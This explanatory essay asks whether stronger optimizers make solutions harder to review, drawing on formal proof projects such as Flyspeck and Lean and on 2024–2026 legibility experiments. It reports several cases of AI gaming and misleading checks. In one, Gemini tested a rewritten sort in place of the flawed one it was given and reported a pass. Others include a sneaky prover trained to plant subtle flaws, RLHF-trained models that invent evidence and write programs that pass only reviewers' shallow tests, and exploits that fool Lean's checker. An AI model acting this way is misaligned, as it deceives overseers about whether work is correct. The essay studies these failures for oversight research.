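# Does review get more expensive as stronger optimizers produce solutions that are harder to read?

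## What a reviewer checks, and the claim that review is cheap

A formal specification states precisely what a solution must satisfy, in a form that lets a machine test or prove whether a given solution conforms. Engineers and mathematicians give specifications to optimizers, which are any processes that search for a conforming solution, such as a solver, a trained model or a group of AI agents. Sometimes an optimizer finds an unintended satisfaction, a solution that meets the specification as written but is not what the specification's author wanted. One reply is that this matters little, because a person will look at the result and notice. That reply fits solutions that people can read. Optimizers now also produce million-line proofs, code that nobody opens and designs that nobody can explain, and it is unclear how far the reply applies to these.

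### A sort that returns nothing

A specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, defines a list as sorted if it is empty, has one element, or has every neighbouring pair in the right order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, even when given 3, 1, 2, meets this specification because the empty list is sorted by definition. The program would pass any test of the specification, and one could prove in a line that it always will.

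GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants and favouring those that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Anyone who reads such a program can see the fault in seconds, because code that ignores its input can't be sorting it.

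The obvious fix is to also require the output to have the same members as the input. The quicksort *Case Study*, from a tutorial for the proof-oriented programming language F*, uses this requirement but points out that a program could still keep one copy of a repeated number and drop the rest. *Software Foundations* and Sullivan's *Week 9*, from a programming course, rule this out by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, a rearrangement with nothing lost or added.

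| Requirement on the output | What a program may return for 2, 1, 2 |
| --- | --- |
| In order | an empty list |
| In order, same members as the input | 1, 2 |
| In order, a permutation of the input | 1, 2, 2 |

Even the last row has no requirement on speed. A program that tried one rearrangement after another until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements.

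Suppose the sorting routine with the empty-list fault sits inside several thousand lines of unfamiliar code, and returns an empty list only when one setting is on and the input has more than a million entries. The reader has to find the routine, work out what the rest of the code expects from it, notice the unusual branch and decide whether it was intended. That could take days, and the reader may finish without finding the fault. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* reports a related problem. An early version of Google's Gemini model, given a deliberately flawed insertion sort and asked to write a test, rewrote the sort correctly, ran the test on the rewrite and reported a pass. To catch that, a reader has to compare the code that was tested with the code the model was given.

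The one-line program and the buried one differ in legibility, which is how easily a given reviewer can follow a solution and judge it correctly in a given time. Review cost is the expert time, machine time and money needed to reach a stated level of confidence that a solution does what its author wanted.

### Three checks

"Checking" a solution can mean three things. A conformity check tests whether the solution meets the specification, which a machine can often do. In output review, a person reads the solution to judge whether it does what the specification's author wanted. In a specification audit, the auditor judges whether the specification matches what its author meant, without reading the solution.

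Let S be the set of solutions that meet the specification and W the set of solutions the specification's author would accept. The conformity check tests whether a solution x is in S, and output review tests whether x is in W. An unintended satisfaction is a solution in S but not in W. The specification audit tests whether every solution in S is also in W. If so, any x that passes the conformity check is in W, and nobody needs to read it.

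That inference is sound, so one audit covers every solution the optimizer ever returns. But the audit has to account for every member of S, including solutions nobody has produced yet. The auditor has to anticipate the empty-list program, for example, which a reviewer of GenProg's output would have in front of them.

No proof can close this gap, because W exists only in somebody's head. Software Foundations quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent, which catches slips but not an omission common to both versions. For example, one of its exercises has students prove two definitions of "sorted" equivalent, but the empty list satisfies both, so neither definition alone rules out a sorting function that always returns the empty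 list.

### What a proof checker establishes

For long solutions, the most reliable form of conformity check is formal proof. A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians usually leave out because a competent reader can supply them, and each step applies one of a fixed list of rules. A small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows. It doesn't have to search for the proof, so it can stay simple however much ingenuity went into finding it.

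Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof checker, and most of the recent AI-generated formal proofs are written in it. Its kernel checks the proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) wants such a kernel to be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely. Because programs are also mathematical objects, Lean can be used to prove things about software too.

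What Lean proves is a formal statement: the theorem as encoded for the proof checker, including every definition it depends on. De Moura gives an example from a project in which Anthropic's Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. In ordinary notation the main theorem is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes.

A patient outsider can read that. The size limit is a side effect of how the AI built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would remove it. Working out what the equation doesn't guarantee takes more thought. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Whether the project's functions shrink anything or follow the zlib format depends on how the project defined them. As a further check on this, the Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.

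Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits belief in a formal proof into two questions. The first is whether it is a derivation under the rules, which a machine can answer. The second is what theorem it proves, which only a person can answer, because it requires comparing the formal statement with an informal claim. To make that comparison, the reader needs the assumptions, the statement and the definitions underneath the statement, and can skip everything else. If the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal claim, the result is a misformalization, and the checker will still accept a proof of it.

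Lean's reference manual sets out what each level of checking buys:

- Blue double tick marks in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement, given the files it imports. An imported result may still rest on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem exposes such placeholders, along with any extra assumptions.
- A separate tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proofs through the kernel and catches some attempts to get around it.
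- For the strictest check the reviewer writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool named comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that statement.

The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so the strictest check applies here. Even with that check, the reader still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the comparator tool and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

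A reviewer who relies on the kernel assumes that it is correct. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, describes a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even under comparator. De Moura's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces the bug to a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The same files got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, through an unrelated bug. The developers fixed both. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, on the reasoning that disagreement between them exposes bugs that a single kernel would miss. That reasoning is sensible, even though both checkers failed in this case.

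A second episode bears more directly on legibility. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue ticks beside a proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The proof exploits a fault in how Lean handles text, though Lean's kernel was sound. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem was enormous, so a mathematician can tell at a glance that something is wrong with one this short. The Indian Express reports that Claude's formalization of the same theorem runs to 13 million lines, and a reader would not notice a similar trick there at a glance.

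### The cheap-review defense

The cheap-review defense is the argument that unintended satisfaction is a minor problem because reviewers notice it quickly. In its best version, even ordinary reviewers can do this, because an optimizer that exploits a loophole tends to find an easy one, and easy loopholes leave obvious defects, such as an empty list, a simulated creature that topples over when it should walk, or a lens more than twenty metres thick. A reviewer who sees one such defect can reject the solution without understanding it. Often the score alone is suspicious. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier, where near-perfect solutions appeared far too early. The experimenter investigated and found that enormous forces overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero. Each discovery also lets the author close the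 loophole in the specification and run the search again, as the GenProg researchers did until they had properly repaired programs.

When a solution is too long to read, the defender can still propose that the machine prove it correct and that people read only the statement of what was proved. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the most confident case for this. He argues that AI hallucinations won't matter, because the proof checker will reject every invalid proof, and that people will need to look at AI-written code no more than they now look at the machine code a compiler emits. He grants that the difficulty moves to getting the specification right, but thinks that writing a specification is far easier than writing the proof by hand. The proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, supports the second point, since 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.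 The old objection to formal proof was the labor it required. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate of one working week to formalize a single textbook page, and AI has since cut that time enormously. De Moura usefully suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, this would rule out the empty list as an answer, because the fast program would have to return whatever the slow one returns.

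The fallback is a good argument for specification audit, but anyone who makes it concedes that output review has stopped working. The track record of output review is also weaker than it looks. Lehman and colleagues picked their anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers who had noticed something odd, so a loophole that nobody noticed could not have reached them. Problems were not always easy to notice or possible to fix. Physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with every atom at the same point in space. They patched their model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration. In another project, the experimenters were delighted with their high-scoring maps of underground rock until a specialist in seismic data dismissed the maps as absurd. In each of these cases, somebody already knew roughly what a good answer looked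 like.

### Four claims, and four ways to be illegible

The worry that stronger optimizers will defeat review bundles together claims that can be true or false separately:

- The legibility claim: stronger optimizers produce less legible solutions.
- The cost claim: less legible solutions cost more to review.
- The escape claim: more unintended satisfactions therefore escape notice.
- The audit claim: auditing the specification avoids the problem.

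A stronger optimizer might find shorter and cleaner solutions, as a better mathematician often does, which would make the legibility claim false. The cost claim fails wherever people have grounds for confidence other than reading the solution, as Kleppmann argues about compilers. Review can also take more work without anything slipping through, if people do that work or refuse to use what they cannot review. So evidence that review takes more work does not by itself support the escape claim. A stronger optimizer might also produce fewer solutions that meet the requirements in unintended ways, so fewer would get past reviewers even if reviewers caught a smaller share of them.

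The audit claim is a proposed remedy, and it could hold even if everything else on the list is true. Guaranteed-safe AI depends on it. Under this group of proposals, people use an AI's output only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. The claim fails if specifications become as hard to read as solutions. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes how this could happen. A guarantee about the software that controls a nuclear reactor may need to cover the compiler, the chip and temperature fluctuations. Each addition lengthens the statement that people must review, and reviewing it may become as hard as the original problem. A short statement can also hide an assumption. For example, a proof that a translation preserves a program's behaviour can assume that the program terminates, which may make the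 proof useless.

The legibility claim should be split further, because solutions become hard to read for different reasons. A harder search could plausibly lead to longer or stranger solutions. The volume of material depends more on the price of producing it, and poor exposition depends more on whether anyone asked for a readable account.

Length is the most familiar reason a solution is hard to review. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, observes that machine proofs suffer from too much detail rather than the gaps one might expect. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human original. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and a commenter there reports values around 1,000 for some results. Every line of such a proof may be routine, but the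 reader runs out of time to check them all. More readers or a machine can help.

Even a very small solution can be hard to understand if it is strange. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks evolved to learn which foods were poisonous. The best ones had almost no connections and ignored most of their input, and the researchers could not at first see how they worked. The experiment had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so the networks could answer correctly by reversing their most recent reward. Extra reviewers would have helped little until one of them thought to check the order of presentation. Strangeness can also make a solution easier to review if it violates a firm expectation the reviewer holds, as with the twenty-metre lens.

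A large volume of work can be hard to review even if each item is clear. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October 2026. Reviewers can sample from a set like that to estimate how much of it is sound. Sampling works badly on one long proof, because a single wrong step invalidates it.

Poor exposition is the only cause that a rewrite can fix. Computational Complexity notes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write an explanation that others can follow. This doesn't harm the conformity check because, as Pollack points out, explanation doesn't affect whether a formal proof is correct. But he adds that it may matter a great deal to the person deciding whether the formal statement expresses the original claim, so a missing explanation also makes the specification audit take more work.

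## The Kepler conjecture: a proof its referees could not certify

Mathematicians faced unreadable solutions well before AI could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The proof combined about 300 pages of argument with large computer calculations. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls hoping for swift publication because the problem had a history of false claims, one of which he had rebutted himself. Full publication took nearly eight years.

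### How the proof became hard to read

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so a proof has to reduce the question to finitely many balls. Hales and Ferguson did this by dividing space into regions around the balls and scoring how full each region was, so that a limit on every local score implied the limit for the whole packing. The two most natural ways to divide space don't work, because both allow small clusters that are denser than 74%. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), explains that the pair therefore designed their own scoring rule and let it become complicated and inelegant to reduce the computation. The paper that sets out the rule is 49 pages long.

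Hales and Ferguson were searching for a proof that computers could finish, and they gave up some readability to get it. This supports one version of the legibility claim.

### What twelve referees could establish

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned the proof to twelve referees. *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the detailed proof in 2006. Its editors' foreword, quoted in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), describes a three-year reviewing seminar at Eötvös University. The reviewers found every specific assertion they tested in detail to be essentially correct, and they became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But part of the proof was a large number of inequalities with little internal structure, and the editors thought people could not reliably check every step.

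The code was no easier to check. Hales's calculations took more than 50,000 lines in several programming languages, and Ferguson's took another 137,000 lines of C. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the panel declared itself 99% certain after four years. Hales says the referees became exhausted and quit. The *Annals* published an abridged version of the proof in 2005, a year before the detailed one appeared. It also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which reviewers might not check the computer part line by line but will examine how the authors guarded against error.

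The referees could not certify the proof because they had, in effect, checked only a sample of it. According to Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, they found no errors in the many parts they checked. But while preparing a more detailed version, Hales's team found that one argument in the published proof was incomplete, and they needed a substantial new argument to finish it. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report correcting hundreds of smaller errors during the later work. They also found a bug in one of the original programs, which by luck had not affected its output.

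None of these errors overturned the theorem, so the referees' confidence was justified. But a dozen experts missed them in years of checking. The errors were ordinary mistakes rather than unintended ways of satisfying the requirements, and the referees were in effect doing a conformity check by hand.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003, Hales announced the Flyspeck project, which would produce a formal proof of the conjecture that did not depend on referees to check it. The proof would cover both the written argument and the computer calculations. Teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the work, which was finished in August 2014. They mainly used HOL Light, a proof checker older than Lean, and used another, Isabelle, for one part. Hales estimates that the proof took 20 work-years and is about half a million lines long.

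Hales rewrote the 1998 proof before the team formalized it. At one point the text approached 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a different way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. The list of potential counterexamples that the computer had to rule out grew from 2,771 to 18,762. The change was still worthwhile, because a machine would check the cases, while people had to write the text.

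The calculations had three parts:

- **Listing the candidates.** Each possible counterexample has a pattern of neighbouring balls, which the proof represents as a graph. The team proved that the list of graphs was complete.
- **Eliminating them.** For each graph, the computer showed that no real arrangement of balls could fit the pattern. This required 43,078 linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities, and took about 15 hours to verify.
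- **Proving the supporting inequalities.** The proof relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities about distances, angles and volumes. Verifying them took about 5,000 processor-hours.

The second part shows why a checker need not trust the program that found the answer. Hales and colleagues give a small example with the constraints x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. An outside program, which may contain bugs, suggests multiplying the first constraint by 0.704 and adding the second, which gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. But since x is at least 5 and y is not negative, the left side is at least 8.52, so the constraints contradict each other. The outside program has to search for 0.704, but the checker can confirm that it works with a few lines of arithmetic, and would reject a number that didn't.

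The third part was harder because an inequality has to hold at infinitely many points. The team used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive whenever x lies between 1 and 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between about 0.79 and 1.11, so the calculation shows only that the difference is at least about −0.11. Splitting the range at 1.5 and repeating the calculation gives a positive lower limit on both halves, which proves the inequality. The real inequalities had up to six variables, and the team needed sharper estimates as well as splitting to keep the number of pieces manageable.

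HOL Light carries out even basic arithmetic as steps of logic, so the formal check was slow. Hales had reworked the inequalities until an ordinary program could check them in about ten hours, and the formal check took roughly 500 times as much processor time. On 32 processor cores, it finished in less than a week. A second run at Radboud University used 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

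Flyspeck took twenty work-years, which may well be more time than the referees put in. But a skeptic can now repeat the main part of the check on a laptop in about five hours without understanding the proof, whereas a skeptic in 2003 would have had to start reading from the beginning. Formalizing also takes far less time now. The Indian Express reports that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and quotes Hales as saying that automatic formalization became "a practical reality in 2026".

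### What people still had to read

Flyspeck left its readers with a statement to judge. A packing is a set V of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, in which any two different points are at least 2 apart. The formal statement says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing both sides by r³ shows why this is the Kepler conjecture. A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the left side becomes the density of the packing inside a spherical container of radius r, apart from balls that straddle its edge. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, where c/r allows for those edge effects and approaches zero as the container grows.

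The team worked to make this statement easy to audit. It counts points instead of mentioning volume, as a more obvious version would, so a reader doesn't have to check a formal theory of volume. Hales notes that a cubical container would have removed even π from the statement. The remaining terms, such as square root, distance and the size of a finite set, also have formal definitions that could be wrong, so the team proved a separate theorem listing their familiar properties. One such property is that the square root of a non-negative number squares back to that number.

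The reader also has to trust the checker. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines long, with ten rules of inference and three axioms, and the team replayed the main part of the proof in a second checker, HOL Zero. The list of graphs had been proved complete in Isabelle, and someone translated that result by hand into HOL Light, which accepted it as an assumption. Hales considered this translation the weakest part of the verification. An auditor therefore has to compare the two versions of the statement, including the definitions they depend on. The official account also includes advice from Mark Adams, a team member, that an auditor should assume malicious intent. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise calls for tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

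### Four colors and 200 terabytes

The four-color theorem is the result that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with programs that worked through about a billion cases. Some mathematicians objected that the proof gave no insight. Others doubted that anyone could be sure the programs were correct and proved what the theorem required. The length of the code was not the main difficulty, since a later version of the proof used fewer than 3,000 lines of C. Georges Gonthier answered the doubts about correctness with a formal proof in the proof checker Coq, covering both the programs and the mathematics. *Two articles on formal computer proof* (2005) links to press coverage of Gonthier's proof from that year.

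The statement needs careful definitions, which *Four color theorem* reproduces from Gonthier's 2008 article. Regions must be connected, so a country with a detached province doesn't count as one region. Two regions are adjacent only if they touch somewhere other than a corner, which is a point where at least three regions meet. Without that exception the theorem would be false, because a pie cut into five slices would need five colors. A reader can work through these definitions in a few minutes.

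The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is impossible. They wrote the question as a logical formula with a variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. For each triple, such as 3, 4, 5, the formula requires at least one true variable and at least one false one. A solver running on 800 processor cores took about two days to show that no assignment works. The resulting proof was almost 200 terabytes, and they extracted a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

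*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check by a formally verified program. Solving the problem again took 508 processor-days. Converting the record into a more detailed format took 871 processor-days and expanded it from 175 to 389 terabytes. The check took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as the solving. So mechanical checking can take more computation than finding the solution, but it needs only computers, and this checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

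| Result | What a reader would have faced | Mechanical check | What a person still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-color theorem | About a billion cases | Formal proof in Coq by 2005 | One sentence and a few definitions about maps |
| Kepler conjecture | About 300 pages and 187,000 lines of code | About 5,000 processor-hours for the largest part | One inequality, its definitions and a hand-copied assumption |
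| Pythagorean triples | Almost 200 terabytes | 2,608 processor-days | The rule for turning triples into a formula |

In all three cases, reading the whole solution had become impractical or impossible. A machine took over the conformity check, and people only had to audit the specification, which was tiny compared with the proof. The argument that review can stay easy relies on this division of work when solutions grow too long to read, and it worked in these cases.

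### Why these audits were easy

The audits were easy largely because mathematicians had already agreed on what the statements meant. Kepler wrote his conjecture almost four centuries before anyone proved it, so a prover could not quietly choose a more convenient claim. Lagarias notes, however, that mathematicians settled on a rigorous definition of packing density only in the twentieth century. Because that definition concerns the limit as the container grows, removing every ball from any finite region, however large, does not change the density. Under the theorem, a packing with an enormous hole in it can therefore still be one of the densest. Specialists know and accept this, but an auditor new to the definition might well miss it.

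It also helped that people wanted little more than a valid proof. To know whether the Kepler conjecture is true, any proof of the right statement will do, however ugly. A valid proof is less useful to people who wanted an explanation. Cambridge University Press says that mathematicians wanted to understand why the pyramid is best, and a machine check of half a million lines doesn't show them why.

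The same conditions can hold for the AI-generated proofs of 2026. Xataka reports that a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, used an existing one-line definition from Lean's shared library that the proof's author had not written. A new definition can take far more work to audit, especially when experts disagree about what it should capture, as physicists do over what a proof about Yang–Mills theory must establish.

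## Experiments on whether optimized solutions become harder to judge

The Kepler referees reviewed one solution from one search, so their experience can't show whether a less intense search would have produced something easier to read. Researchers can test this by training a model on a fixed set of problems and asking people to judge its solutions from before and after the training. Two groups did this in 2024. Their models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the exact figures are out of date, but the experiments' designs separate causes that are mixed together in real cases.

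### Rewarding only the right answer

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family had to write out a solution ending in a number. It had already received light training on math texts, including human-written solutions, and its early solutions were easy to follow.

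The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. An automatic grader compared the final number with the known answer. The reward depended only on that comparison and a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

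To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The reviewers could not use a calculator or scratch paper and were instructed to guess if time ran out. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and received no feedback on their judgments. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments across all versions of the model and dropped four people who did no better than chance.

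In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reviewers could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. They made more mistakes and took longer to reach a correct verdict on solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into training, with nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Their performance declined most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where review is most needed.

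In this small setting, stronger optimization produced less legible solutions, which took more effort to judge. The scoring may inflate this result. Reviewers had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the grader marked solutions right or wrong by the final number alone. A reviewer who sensibly rejected an incoherent solution with the right final number was therefore presumably counted as mistaken.

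### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

The same researchers also tried to train for accuracy and legibility together. They used a prover-verifier game, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. The aim is for the pair to have two properties:

- **Completeness.** The prover's solution to every problem is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
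- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Real models only approximate these properties. Soundness also requires an adversary, because a verifier that has seen only honest mistakes may still accept a deliberate one. The prover is therefore instructed to play either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. In the sneaky role, the prover is told that it is writing a study aid and should include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

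Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. Then the prover, in both of its roles, trains against that verifier. Its new solutions go into the data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

The reward that worked best depends first on how convincing a solution is. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so their relative scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. A solution that is not above average gets a reward of −1, even if it is right. Above the average, a right solution gains its relative score and a wrong one loses that amount. If the top solution is wrong and the next one is right, the rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1. In the sneaky role, the first two rewards would be 2 and −1. The reward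 therefore penalizes the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier can't follow, which pushes it towards solutions that are easy to check.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The human reviewers also became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to judge.

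The gain in legibility came with a loss of correctness, known as the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover kept about half of the improvement produced by training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

The human test supports the claim that review gets harder, but it doesn't show whether more mistakes get past reviewers, and so whether a user would be safer with the legible model. Reviewers saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which removed the advantage of a model that makes fewer mistakes. At the accuracies above, the legible model gets 40 problems in 100 wrong and the other model gets 20 wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers miss a fifth of the legible model's mistakes and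 two-fifths of the other's. Eight mistakes would then get through in each case.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked well when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in pretraining, but became unstable when it had used a ten-thousandth. In one sample from the unstable training, the prover filled its solution with statements that it would define useful concepts, and gave 385 dollars as the answer to the question about Shawna's father. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen settings may explain these failures. If they don't explain the failure with the tiny verifier, then training an optimizer to write for a reader can fail when the reader is too much weaker than the optimizer.

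They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, not for being correct. Reviewers did not become noticeably better at judging its solutions. With the sneaky prover, reviewers became worse at spotting the flaws as training went on. Both findings come from a pilot study with ten reviewers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

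### Rewarding answers that people approve

When a model is trained only for correct answers, the reader's reaction doesn't affect its reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models whose reward depended on a reader's likely verdict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Asking a person about every output would be too expensive, so developers use an automatic stand-in that predicts the person's approval.

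In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program to solve a competition-style problem. Reviewers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The 35 reading reviewers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten programming reviewers were computing or engineering students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

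For the reading task, the researchers tried two substitutes for human approval. One was trained on careful judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they first observed reviewers, who usually ran two or three simple tests. They therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests in the collection and 0 otherwise. This crude rule matched reviewers' verdicts more closely than actual correctness did.

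| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, reviewers approved more outputs in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more correct. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to the model failing different questions. In the first reading case, reviewers did worse than chance after training. The programming result comes from only ten reviewers and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

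On the programming task, reviewers put slightly more effort into the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 for the starting model's and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers gave up on following the logic and relied on testing. The starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the reviewer wrote, even when they did worse than the starting model's on the full set of tests. On the reading task, the trained model became better at inventing evidence, choosing misleading quotations and arguing consistently for the wrong answer.

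The programming experiment comes closest to testing whether people notice solutions that meet a specification in unintended ways. The specification required passing two simple tests, but the goal was a program that passed all of the roughly 34 tests for each problem. Training found programs that met the specification without being correct, and reviewers missed many of them because their checks covered roughly the same things as the specification. In the evolution anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, the experimenter could usually see something that the score didn't measure, such as a creature falling over. Low-effort review works as a defense when the reviewer has that kind of independent view, and it weakens when an optimizer trains on a model of the reviewer.

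More errors escaped review in this experiment, because reviewers missed a larger share of them and the model did not become more accurate. The prover-verifier experiment had not settled whether this would happen, and this result settles it only for training on imitated approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled reviewers far less often.

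This result does not contradict the grade-school experiment, in which training on correctness made solutions harder to judge, because the two experiments measured different things. Kirchner and colleagues counted every mistaken verdict, including rejections of right answers, and their reviewers were often confused. Wen and colleagues focused on wrong answers that reviewers accepted, and their reviewers were often persuaded. A model with no reward for readability can drift into gibberish, which a careful reviewer can refuse to approve. Refusing confusing answers does not protect against a model rewarded for approval, because that reward encourages errors that look right.

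### Later studies with reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have widely adopted the kind of training that produced the gibberish. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they are typically trained with rewards for answers that an automatic grader marks correct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how this training affects the written reasoning.

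They measured whether the reasoning is sufficient for a reader to work out the answer. They deleted the answer from the text, then asked a second model, the checker, to answer twice, once with the question and the reasoning and once with the reasoning alone. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match. For a puzzle about flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, reasoning that writes out the grid after each step would pass. Reasoning that only names the steps would usually fail, because without the question the checker doesn't have the numbers in the grid. The test is lenient, since reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

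Training a small model for correct answers made its reasoning less sufficient on 17 of 40 types of puzzle. Sufficiency reliably improved where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, but fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. This counts against the idea that better solvers are always harder to follow.

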